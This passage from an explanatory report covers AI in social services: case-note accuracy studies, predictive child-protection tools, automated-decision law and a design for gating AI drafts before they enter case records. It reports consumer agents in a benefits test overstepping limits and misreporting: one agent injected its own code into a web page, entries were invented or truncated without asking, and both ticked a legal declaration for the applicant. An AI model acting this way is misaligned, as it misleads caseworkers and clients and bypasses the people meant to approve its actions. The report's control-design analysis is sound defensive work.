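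They tested the harder task more thoroughly. For 100 families, 25 from each of four bands of case length, the model had to summarise every note and then answer yes or no to whether the note showed work towards a given activity in the family's plan. The lead author read all 6,031 notes and settled the ambiguous ones with colleagues from the agency.

The model agreed with her on 80 per cent of the notes in short cases and 73 per cent in long ones. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that closed within 145 days and 0.40 for those that lasted between 233 and 387 days. It was 0.47 in the longest cases, so agreement did not fall steadily as cases got longer.

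The model's main problem was marking irrelevant notes as relevant, which it did with 47 per cent of them in cases lasting 233 to 387 days. It also missed about 13 to 15 per cent of the relevant notes, whatever the length of the case. A worker who relied on it to shorten a long file would get many irrelevant notes and miss about one in seven of the relevant ones.

Some of these errors look fixable. The researchers had removed names for privacy, so the model often couldn't identify which parent had done something. It also failed to connect a goal about mental health treatment with a hospital's initials and a "Form 1", a term from mental health care. A larger model, or one with a glossary, might do better.

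Professionals also disagreed with each other. Under one plan, the agency was to engage a family mediator for two separated parents. The parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them, although mediation was not her job. The agency's own researchers said that management might not count this as progress, but they also recognised that workers often go beyond their formal duties to build trust. A model can't settle the question by reading more carefully, because the agency has not decided what counts as progress.

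Perron and colleagues are more optimistic about the same class of model. They report that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model sorts 50,000 case notes in 48 hours, which would take a person nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes a note. They also cite research in which it matched human accuracy on classification. The two views need not conflict, because whether a note mentions alcohol is a much narrower question than whether a visit moved a family towards its goals. An agency could use the model for the first question and not the second.

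In CELCIS's *Emerging Insights*, a webinar on AI in child protection, Shion Guha, one of the Canadian researchers, says that current AI tools face a computational limit in long, complex cases, where workers most want help. His case-note study does not establish this. It covers one agency, one small model and anonymised text, and the paper suggests that better prompts or access to specialist knowledge could reduce some of the errors. The study is still a good reason to test a tool separately on long cases, because an overall accuracy figure could hide the worst results.

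### Administrative uses only

The most cautious way to adopt AI is to confine it to administration, which gives an agency much of the benefit with little risk. Software can index policy manuals, find duplicate records and check whether a file contains the required forms. Staff can verify this work before it affects any client. Perron and colleagues recommend starting with administrative tasks so that an organisation learns how to oversee AI before trying harder ones.

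In the same webinar, Joanna Redden, who studies how governments use data, describes a tightly controlled database in Manchester that gave caseworkers timely information from other services during a crisis. Without it, they would have had to telephone one busy office after another. The database did not assign anyone a risk score. Suppliers often sell prediction together with faster access to information, but an agency may need only the faster access.

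The weakness of this position is that administration is difficult to separate from casework. Summarizing a meeting seems administrative, but a judge may read the summary when deciding a case. A duplicate-record tool that merges two people with the same name could attach one man's convictions to another man's file. Agencies that take this position still need to check where each output will be used.

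### Decision support with human review

Supporters of decision support argue that people's decisions can be poorly informed without it. In Los Angeles County, a child protection supervisor may oversee 20 to 40 open investigations at once and depends on what each caseworker reports. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the county's predictive model, said in the webinar that the tool gathers in one click a family history that had taken a supervisor 41 clicks to find.

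Each night the model analyses new investigations using hundreds of details from county records going back to 1998, then emails supervisors about a small number that may need extra attention. It does not recommend removing a child. The county tried it in three of its 19 regional offices, and Putnam-Hornstein says deaths and near-deaths fell by more than 20 per cent there, compared with high-risk cases in offices where supervisors did not receive the alerts.

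It is too early to say whether that result holds up, but if it does, a blanket ban would lead to more children dying. The claim comes from the model's developers, and Putnam-Hornstein did not give the number of deaths or say that the county had chosen the pilot offices at random. Child deaths are rare, so chance can greatly affect the results. If the three offices would normally have had 20 deaths and near-deaths, a 20 per cent fall would mean four fewer, a change that can easily happen from one year to the next. The extra attention may also have done more good than the prediction, and supervisors might have achieved as much with the one-click history and no score.

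Her colleague Rhema Vaithianathan says that independent researchers ran randomised trials of the team's tools, including one in Colorado, and consistently found smaller racial disparities in workers' decisions. She says this is because workers tend to confuse race with risk until they see that most families of colour have low scores. She also says that workers have found the tool weaker on sexual abuse, because those families often have little recorded history. A low score in such a case should therefore not reassure workers or their supervisors.

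All of this depends on a reviewer who can disagree with the tool, and neither MiDAS nor the Dutch model had one. Studies of the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, give evidence of how often workers disagree with it.

### Automatic approval, but never automatic refusal

There is a case for letting software approve benefit claims on its own but never refuse them. A wrongful approval loses the public some money, but a wrongful refusal may leave a family without food while it tries to find out why. Requiring a person to approve every straightforward claim would also harm people who qualify, because they would wait longer for their benefits.

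An office with 1,000 renewals that each take a worker half an hour would need 500 hours of staff time. If software could safely approve 700 of them, workers could spend 100 minutes instead of 30 on each of the remaining 300. Clients with complicated lives would then get the most human attention. This works only if the agency doesn't cut staff when it adopts the software.

Perron and colleagues would presumably object to automatic approvals, since they oppose automated eligibility decisions without meaningful oversight and make no exception for approvals. Their objection has some merit, because an approval can also harm a client if the agency later decides that it paid her too much and wants the money back. An agency that approves claims automatically should therefore bear the cost of its errors, unless the client deliberately gave false information. In the United States, that would be expensive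 for states that must share the cost of food assistance when their error rates are high.

The agency also has to define refusal broadly enough to include partial awards and long delays. If it awards $180 a month to a client entitled to $240, it has refused her $60. If claims the software doesn't approve wait six weeks for a worker, the delay amounts to a refusal for someone with no money. When the software sends a claim to a worker, a note that it could not approve the claim may make the worker suspicious from the start. A neutral message such as "needs a person", with the missing evidence listed, would prejudge the case less.

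The rule does not carry over to child protection, which has no generous default. Automatically closing investigations would spare innocent families an intrusion, but it could leave other children in danger. Los Angeles is now testing its model as a way to identify families that the county could safely direct to community services instead, and a team discusses each case. Because an error could be grave, the team should continue to make a real decision in each case.

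### No predictive tools in child protection

Some parents and researchers want agencies to keep predictive tools out of child protection altogether. They argue mainly that a model learns from an agency's records, which show which families were reported and investigated rather than which children suffered harm. Guha told the webinar that such models often learn patterns of intervention instead of the underlying danger. A poor family that uses many public services leaves many records, while a wealthy family with a private doctor may leave almost none.

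The choice of data can also penalize parents for defending themselves. The Canadian paper cites earlier research that found that some tools use a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment. Such a tool might therefore rate a mother as higher risk because she disputed a false allegation.

For a 2022 paper, Logan Stapleton and colleagues held design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the US child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would continue existing problems or make them worse. They proposed other uses of data to support families, and some suggested alternatives with little or no technology. The group was too small to show what most parents think, but some of those with the most at stake questioned whether agencies should be predicting their behaviour at all.

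Past failures strengthen their case. Redden and her colleagues identified 61 automated systems that government agencies in several countries had paused or cancelled by 2021, in child welfare and other fields. Agencies often did so because of a combination of lawsuits, protests and doubts about effectiveness. In one case, she said, authorities cancelled a system meant to identify children at risk of sexual exploitation, then repurposed it to predict which children might become involved in crime. Schools wrongly excluded some children as a result. A family that accepts data-sharing to get help cannot be sure that its data will be used only for that purpose.

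Evidence from England is also discouraging. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built predictive models with four local authorities and reported in 2020 that none met the accuracy standard it had set in advance. These models were built to predict different outcomes from those in Los Angeles, using far fewer cases, so the American tools could still perform better.

Vaithianathan replies that child protection agencies already predict risk, often badly. Workers fill in paper assessments by counting past reports, and she says nobody questioned the accuracy or bias of those forms for 20 years. Rejecting the software would leave the forms in place. This is a fair point against anyone who compares an algorithm with perfect judgement, but critics can consistently object to both paper and algorithmic tools. Guha notes that Ontario's Human Rights Commission has criticised both.

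On present evidence, the case for a ban is strongest where staff would use a score to help decide whether to investigate a family or remove a child. It is weaker for a tool that only flags open investigations for a supervisor to examine more closely. Even there, Redden argues that the agency should have to prove both that the tool works and that it will not cause harm, and the Los Angeles pilot has not yet met that standard. An independent evaluator would need to count families who faced more intrusion for no good reason, as well as deaths and injuries. The county has begun to extend the tool beyond the three pilot offices. If it adds the others in random order, those still waiting can serve as a fair comparison until all 19 offices have the tool.

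## What do laws and official guidance require?

A council in England and a SNAP office in Michigan could buy the same software and run it under very different rules. Clients can enforce some of these rules in court, while others are a government's orders to its own departments or simply advice. Most of the binding rules govern decisions about a person, such as refusing a benefit. They apply much less to drafting case notes, which is one of the main things caseworkers now use AI for.

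### Official advice in the UK

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), written with the Department of Health and Social Care, is England's first joint guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care. It appeared on 20 November 2026 and is mainly for local authorities, with a quick guide for practitioners. The Department of Health and Social Care says it covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and offers practical advice. The two departments call it a foundation and expect to add to it.

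The new guidance is non-statutory. English councils must follow statutory guidance, such as the government's guidance on safeguarding children, unless they have a good reason to depart from it, but they have no such duty here. A council that ignored the new guidance might struggle to justify this to an inspector or a judge, but it would not break the law merely by ignoring it. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a set of procedures for its staff, noted in May 2026 that there was no statutory guidance on the subject, and the November guidance did not change that.

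Ministers are also promoting AI, and their announcement recommends it for tasks such as searching complex case histories. Given the Canadian case-note study, a council that does this should first test its tool on its own long files.

Official bodies differ on who is responsible for errors. Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations must take responsibility for governing AI and supporting its use. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from the Scottish Social Services Council, which regulates care staff, tells individual workers: "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." It also tells them to be open about AI, get consent from the people they support, and never rely on AI as their only source of information. Both views are reasonable, but workers can check drafts properly only if their employers give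 them the time.

The Scottish council adapted its text from a Welsh guide. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* likewise advises leaving the final decision to human judgement. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) summarises the relevant laws in an annex because Scottish organisations must follow both UK and Scottish legislation. More English guidance is probably coming. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, reports on interviews with suppliers, councils and others, which the government funded partly to inform future guidance.

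### Decisions that software makes alone

The strongest protection for clients in the UK comes from data protection law, which applies to both public bodies and private care companies. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the law's rules on automated decisions. Previously, Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means, with narrow exceptions. The law now generally allows such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

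*Automated decision making*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, lists three conditions that must all be met for the rule to apply: a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved.

Suppose a council's software calculates that a disabled man needs nine hours of home care a week instead of 14, and an officer approves the cut without opening his file. The software has produced a conclusion about him, and losing five hours of help each week is surely significant. The officer could have rejected the cut, but her approval added nothing to the decision, so a court could well treat the decision as fully automated.

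The council would then owe the man four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it, a way to ask for a person to intervene, and a way to contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This puts more of the burden on the client, who may never make the challenge if he is ill or afraid of losing the rest of his care.

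In this example, however, the man has stronger protection because the software used information about his health. The law remains strict for several kinds of sensitive data, including health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Without his explicit consent, the council could take a fully automated decision from such data only if there was a substantial public interest and the decision was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The 2025 Act therefore relaxes the rules much less for adult social care than for, say, a council discount that depends only on income.

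Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to decide claims for the main state benefits if an official is responsible for operating it. Claimants are still entitled to the data protection safeguards, but they cannot insist that a person make the original decision.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

The 2025 Act does not define meaningful human involvement in detail, but anyone judging whether a decision had it must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published for consultation in March, is meant to help organisations apply the test.

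The European Union still has the original Article 22, and its regulators and courts have had longer to work out the article's limits. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also said that a decision is still automated if staff routinely apply an automated profile without influencing the result.

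An Amsterdam appeal court applied this reasoning to Uber in 2023. Uber had dismissed drivers after its software detected suspected fraud, and argued that staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. A benefits agency in the same position would need evidence of what its staff did in each case, not just a policy that calls for review.

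Organisations can also divide a decision between them. A lender rejected a loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score on the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

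The ruling matters for any European authority that buys risk scores. If officials almost always refuse claims above a certain score, the score may legally count as the decision, even if a person signs every letter. It is less clear that the ruling would have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because officials imposed the repayments. A court would have had to decide whether the model's selection of files, by itself, affected the parents enough for the ruling to apply.

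British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU. But they may consider it, and the 2025 Act's reference to profiling could lead them to a similar result.

### Duties that increase with risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems as well as decisions. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers much of what MiDAS did, and it includes systems that only help an official decide.

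Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell clients when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them.

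Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The assessment must cover whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Under Article 86, a client harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if an official made the final decision.

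The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but in July it postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030. Authorities can start earlier, and it would be sensible to write the rights assessment before signing a contract. Until the new duties apply, European clients have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

The list of high-risk uses does not name child protection investigations, so a tool that predicts abuse would be covered only if it fell under another heading, such as eligibility for services. Systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment are exempt, unless they profile people. A tool that just transcribes a benefits interview would probably be exempt.

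The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since 2019 to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including systems with simple fixed rules. Before launching a system, a department completes a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, where a decision's effects are minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

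The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must step in at specific points and make the final decision. Requirements for expert review, notice and explanation also become stricter as the level rises. This approach is a sensible way to use limited staff time, and it considers how reversible a decision is.

The method depends on an honest assessment, but the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire, and a low score saves it work. The Directive requires departments to publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute them. The Directive covers only the federal government. Provinces run child protection, so it does not bind the agency whose notes the Canadian researchers studied.

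### Who may decide a SNAP claim?

American federal policy on AI has a similar limit. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight. They must also offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a system cannot meet these standards, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver.

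The memorandum applies to the Social Security Administration, which is a federal agency, but not to a state that uses AI to process SNAP claims. The term "principal basis" is also open to interpretation, since an agency might claim that a worker's judgement is the real basis for every decision and the software is only an aid.

In 2024 two federal departments issued guidance meant to cover states' use of AI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a plan for programmes it funds, such as Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, published a framework for its 16 nutrition programmes. USDA (2024) counted a tool as affecting people's rights even if it only recommended an eligibility decision for a worker to review. The department wanted states to use AI only where it suited the task and only after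 reducing the risks.

The framework made recommendations and did not change existing SNAP law. Like the EU's AI Act, it did not formally cover software that only follows fixed rules, but it strongly encouraged states to apply the same principles to such software and to check it for bias.

Both departments acted under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, then told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. M-25-21 later replaced the memorandum that USDA had taken its main definitions from. The revocation did not automatically cancel the plans, but a state cannot assume that either still represents federal policy. A state can still use both plans, especially USDA's, as checklists.

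An older, firmer rule in federal law requires states to use merit staff, meaning public employees hired and promoted under civil service standards, to interview SNAP applicants and certify their eligibility. A state cannot give the final decision to a contractor, and the rule is also an obstacle to giving it to software. When Michigan says that eligibility staff remain responsible for decisions involving MiCARA, it is therefore describing a legal requirement as well as a policy. States must also notify USDA if they substantially increase their reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do.

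The rule specifies who must make the decision, but a merit employee who approves every flag in ten seconds still formally complies with it. If the flag is wrong, the client's main protection is a hearing, where SNAP rules and the constitutional right to due process both apply.

### The controls compared

The table lists the main binding instruments. It leaves out the British guidance and the 2024 American plans because agencies can lawfully depart from them.

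| | UK and EU data protection law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Canada's Directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | SNAP law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Organisations that control personal data | Suppliers and the authorities that use the systems | Federal departments | Federal agencies | State agencies |
| From when | EU: May 2018. New UK rules: February 2026 | December 2027 | April 2019, since revised | April 2025, with safeguards due by April 2026 | Already in force |
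| Impact assessment | If the risk to people is high | Yes, by public bodies | Yes, and published | Yes | No, but states must report major automation |
| Testing | No specific AI test | By the supplier | Before launch, then monitoring | Before launch, then monitoring | Samples of cases for payment errors |
| Human review | On request after a fully automated decision | Oversight by competent staff | A person decides at the two higher levels | Oversight suited to the use | Merit staff certify claims |
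| Notice | Of fully automated decisions | Of the use of AI | More at higher levels | Public list of uses | Of the decision, not of AI |
| Explanation | The logic of a fully automated decision | AI's role and the main reasons | More at higher levels | No separate duty | Reasons for the decision |
| Appeal | Right to contest a fully automated decision | Complaint to a regulator | Clients must learn of existing routes | Where appropriate | Fair hearing |
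| Logging | No specific AI log | At least six months | Decisions documented | No set period | Case file must support the decision |
| Labels on AI text | None | Separate rule on machine-readable marks | None | None | None |

Data protection law imposes the most duties when a system decides alone, and many of them no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. An agency therefore has a strong reason to involve a person, which is usually good for clients, but it also has a reason to overstate that person's role.

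### No binding rule on when AI text may enter the record

None of the instruments in the table states when AI-written text may enter a case record, but several set standards for the quality of the record. Data protection law in the UK and EU requires personal data to be accurate. In England, regulations enforced by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the care inspectorate, require care providers to keep an accurate, complete and up-to-date record for each person. SNAP case files must contain enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and correct.

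These duties apply to the finished record. If a worker saves a note that contains a hallucination, the record is inaccurate and the agency may have broken the law, but no rule required a safeguard to stop the note from being saved. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* does list presenting untrue information as fact among AI's risks.

Official advice comes closer to setting a deadline for review. The Department of Health and Social Care calls for AI-written care plans to be reviewed but doesn't say by when. The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC) says workers should check AI recommendations before acting on them. For case notes, that deadline could come too late, because a note may sit in the file for months before anyone acts on it, and by then its author may have forgotten the visit. England's joint guidance would be a suitable place for a clear rule on when a draft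 may be saved, but councils would still be free to ignore it.

Labelling rules also do little to identify AI text in case records. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems that generate text to add a machine-readable mark to it, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. A caseworker cannot see this mark, and it may be lost when she pastes the text into another system. The Act's duty to disclose AI text openly applies to text published to inform the public, so it does not cover confidential case notes.

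Courts are starting to deal with AI-generated social work reports submitted as evidence. In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a 2026 case about care orders for three children, an independent social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to generate an entire report from her notes. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including a comment that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She maintained that the conclusions were hers. The Family Court gave her evidence little weight, partly because she had used AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026).

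The court treated transcription and help with spelling as low-risk uses, and generating a whole report as high-risk. This distinction is useful for expert reports but harder to apply to AI transcription tools, which often both transcribe and generate whole reports.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, wants witnesses to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) describes the proposal as the most contentious part of the consultation. It is not yet a rule, and care cases follow separate family court rules. If the family courts adopted a similar declaration, a social worker who relied on old case notes could find it hard to sign, because she might not be able to tell which notes AI had drafted.

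### How good must a human review be?

Several of the instruments say that a reviewer should be competent and trained, know about automation bias, and have the authority to disagree with the software. None of them sets a minimum time for each case or a share of the software's errors that the reviewer must catch. The EU's AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement when someone is about to lose a benefit.

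Suppose an officer receives 120 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each if she takes no breaks. She may be well trained and free to reject any recommendation, and her manager may sincerely regard the process as human review. A court could later decide that four minutes was too little to consider all the relevant data, but the agency could not have learned this beforehand from any law or official guidance.

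The Cornwall case shows why a reviewer's assurance is not enough. The expert said she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content, yet two of her reports still contained the software's comments. Anyone reading the reports closely should have noticed those comments, and a wrong date or an invented remark would have been much harder to spot.

The standard for meaningful human involvement could reasonably stay flexible. A ten-minute minimum for each review, for example, would waste time on a simple renewal and might encourage staff to spend no longer on a difficult one. An error target is also hard to set before anyone knows how many errors reviewers can realistically catch. But organisations interpret the same flexible wording differently. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance, cites evidence that they already implement meaningful human involvement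 inconsistently.

The 2025 Act allows UK ministers to specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement, without another Act of Parliament. They could, for example, rule out any process in which the reviewer cannot see the evidence behind a recommendation, or require agencies to plant known errors among real cases and record how many their reviewers find.

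## When may AI output enter a case record?

No law sets when AI-written text may enter a client's case record, so each agency must decide. A sensible rule is that AI output enters the record only after a named worker has approved its exact wording. Some products and research prototypes already include parts of a write gate that would enforce this rule, but there is little evidence yet on how well they keep errors out of social services records.

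### How a write gate works

Suppose a social worker has recorded a home visit and wants a case note from it.

1. The AI tool reads the recording and the parts of the file it needs, then writes a draft. Its account has no permission to add, change or delete anything in the case record.
2. The draft goes into a separate holding area. Other staff cannot search this area and other AI tools cannot read it, so nobody relies on the draft too early.
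3. The tool links each claim in the draft to its source, such as a moment in the recording or a line on a payslip. A claim with no source carries a visible warning.
4. A named worker who was at the visit corrects the draft and approves it.
5. The approval covers only that version. The software calculates a fingerprint from the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters so much as a comma. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the approval lapses.
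6. The case management system, not the AI tool, adds the approved text to the record with a provenance label. If the text replaces an older entry, the system keeps the older one too.

If nobody approves the draft, the system does not enter it in the case record. It should still show that a visit took place and that the note is outstanding, because a missing note can also put a child at risk.

The fingerprint guards against a worker's name ending up on text she has never read. This could easily happen if she approved a note and then switched to a different template, because switching makes the tool write the summary again.

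Software can check that a quoted phrase appears in the transcript, but it cannot reliably check that a paraphrase is fair. The transcript may also be wrong, so the source link should play the audio rather than just display the words.

Some claims have no source because nobody asked the question. *MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source prototype that addresses this problem when drafting plans for medical social workers, who help hospital patients with things such as going home and finding care. The software sorts the referral under five headings, then has a language model draft the plan in six steps, from assessment to evaluation. If the referral doesn't mention whether a patient's daughter can look after her, the model is supposed to mark this as unknown instead of guessing. The software also distinguishes between gaps that could undermine the plan, vague statements,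 and details that would merely be useful.

This is better than a template that prompts the tool to write something under every heading. But each step of MedSWFlow uses the results of earlier ones, so a false statement in the assessment could become the priority problem, then a goal, then a service for the family. An agency that copies the design should have a worker check the assessment before the later steps run.

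### Permissions, not instructions

MedSWFlow's rule about unknowns is an instruction to the model, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still produce unsupported content. An agency can accept this risk in a draft, since a person will read it, but not in the step that saves text to the record.

Database permissions prevent unapproved entries more reliably than an instruction to the model does. If the model's account lacks the right to change a record, the database rejects the change regardless of how the model interprets its input. A model told not to save anything until the worker approves would probably comply most of the time, but it processes that instruction together with the transcript and the rest of the file. It might treat a worker's "that's fine", said to a client during the visit, as approval, or follow words in a letter on file as a new instruction.

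The control also has to be in the database rather than on the screen. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test by Propel, a US technology company that works on benefits. Its staff asked two consumer agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in online applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant. When Claude could not operate a drop-down menu, it tried to complete the field by inserting its own code into the web page, which then froze. A greyed-out "save" button would not reliably stop software that can do this.

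*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a firmer design, AgentRunner, for agents that carry out business tasks. One AI model proposes an action and, for riskier tasks, another reviews it, but neither can carry it out. Every action must pass through separate software, the ToolGateway, which checks the request's format, the user's permissions, whose data the action would affect, its risk, and whether it repeats an earlier action. If the risk is medium or high, the gateway stores the action as "pending approval" until a person confirms it. The hold remains if the system restarts.

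The developers tested AgentRunner on 537 tasks from their own commercial platform, which chain businesses use for jobs such as staff schedules and training materials. With a single agent and no controls, the rate of high-risk actions that went ahead without review was 12.8 per cent. With AgentRunner, the rate was 0.5 per cent, rising to 6.3 per cent without its AI reviewer. The developers reported these figures themselves, and none of the tasks involved social services.

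According to Pan and Hou, no agent can bypass the gateway, yet a few risky actions still escaped review. This probably happened because the hold depends on a judgement of risk, and the system initially put about 3.4 per cent of tasks in the wrong category. The failure rate was 1.2 per cent among tasks that received the lightest checks and zero among those that received the fullest. A case record gate can avoid this weakness by holding every AI entry until at least one person approves it, however harmless it looks. The level of risk can then determine how many people must approve the entry.

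The check for repeated actions is also worth copying. If a connection fails just after a save, software that retries could enter the same visit twice, and a later reader might think the worker saw the family on two occasions.

A gate can control only the text that passes through it. In its evidence to the Department for Education, techUK distinguishes AI built into case management systems from standalone tools added on top. An agency can directly limit the permissions of built-in AI. With a standalone tool like Newcastle's, the worker copies the text and pastes it in under her own login, so the system treats it as text she typed. An agency could replace copying with a direct transfer through the gate, and require staff to state the origin of any long passage they paste. Someone determined to evade the gate could still retype the draft, so it mainly protects against accidents and tempting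 shortcuts.

Binti, a company that sells child welfare software, states in *AI in Government Social Services* that all its AI output stays in draft until a person approves it. It also states that caseworkers in San Bernardino County, California, approve every record the tool drafts from their interviews. Binti does not explain whether an approval lapses when the text changes, or whether the finished note shows that AI drafted it. A buyer should ask about both, then test the approval requirement by trying to save an unapproved draft.

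### Different rules for different entries

One home visit can produce a page of description, a new phone number and a warning that someone in the house is violent. Errors in these would have different consequences, so the rules for entering AI output in the case record need to differ for each.

| Type of entry | What AI may do | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative note | Draft it with links to sources | One approval, from a worker who was there |
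| Quotation | Copy the words from the transcript | One approval, after the worker listens to the recording |
| Structured fact, such as income or household members | Suggest a value and show the document it came from | One approval, after the worker compares the two |
| Field that changes a payment | Suggest a value and show the evidence | Two approvals if the change would cut, end or reclaim help, otherwise one |
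| Risk flag, such as self-harm or violence | Point to the relevant passage | Human entry only |
| Field that opens an investigation | Find the relevant records | Human entry only, with a supervisor's agreement |
| Consent, signature or legal declaration | Explain it | Entry only by the person who makes it |

Quotations need a stricter check than the text around them because readers expect quotation marks to enclose a person's exact words. Translated speech needs even more care. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) notes that the council wants a professional human translator to certify every translation used in civil cases, including those made with AI. A social services agency could not afford that for each visit, but it could keep the original words beside the AI translation and label the translation as not checked by a qualified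 person.

Structured facts look exact even when they are guesses. The phone number in Propel's test had an extra digit, and both agents dropped the last one. Claude identified the problem but still entered the shortened number without asking. The testers also supplied no Social Security number, but ChatGPT wrote that the applicant did not have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one and was waiting. A caseworker who saw an empty field would have known to ask, but these answers looked complete. The gate should accept "unknown" as a value and block any value without a source. If a government website won't accept a blank, the agent should stop and hand the form to the worker.

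Both agents also ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement. A caseworker's approval could not have made that true, so the table requires people to make their own declarations.

Propel calls the exercise exploratory rather than a reproducible evaluation, and later versions of these products may do better. The agents were sometimes useful. Claude, for example, detected that the balance on a bank statement differed from the one in the application. An agent could safely report such a discrepancy as long as it is not allowed to decide which figure is right.

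Nava's form-filling assistant avoids some of these errors by checking for gaps early, so a worker can ask for a missing document, such as a medical record, while the client is still there. Route Fifty relays favourable comments from Nava and one user, made when the pilot involved about a dozen staff. Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* describes an evaluation of the tool's accuracy, consistency and oversight. Nava Labs scheduled a presentation of the pilot results for August 2026, but its announcement gives no error rates.

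Because the assistant can complete applications for several benefits, one wrong income figure could end up in all of them. The worker should be able to check shared facts once, before the assistant opens the first form.

Staff in Stearns County, Minnesota, use AI to outline child safety plans without giving it sensitive case data, then add everything specific to the family themselves. Binti reports that this cut the time for each plan from two hours to 30 minutes. An AI tool with no information about a family can still produce a poor outline, but it is much less likely to invent a fact about them. This approach suits documents that consist mostly of risk information, where a gate would require people to enter many of the sentences themselves anyway.

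The rules come together in a short program. "Block" means that the system writes nothing and shows the worker the reason.

```
to save draft D in case record R:
    for each entry E in D:
        if E is "human entry only" and AI wrote it: block
        if E has no source and no worker has vouched for it: block
    people = everyone whose approval matches fingerprint(D)
    if the responsible worker is not among people: block
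    if people are fewer than the strictest entry in D needs: block
    keep the current version of R
    add D to R with its provenance label
```

The program runs inside the case management system, where the AI tool cannot change it. If one entry in a draft needs two approvals, the whole draft would have to wait for both, so the software should let the worker split off that entry and save the rest.

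### What should a provenance label record?

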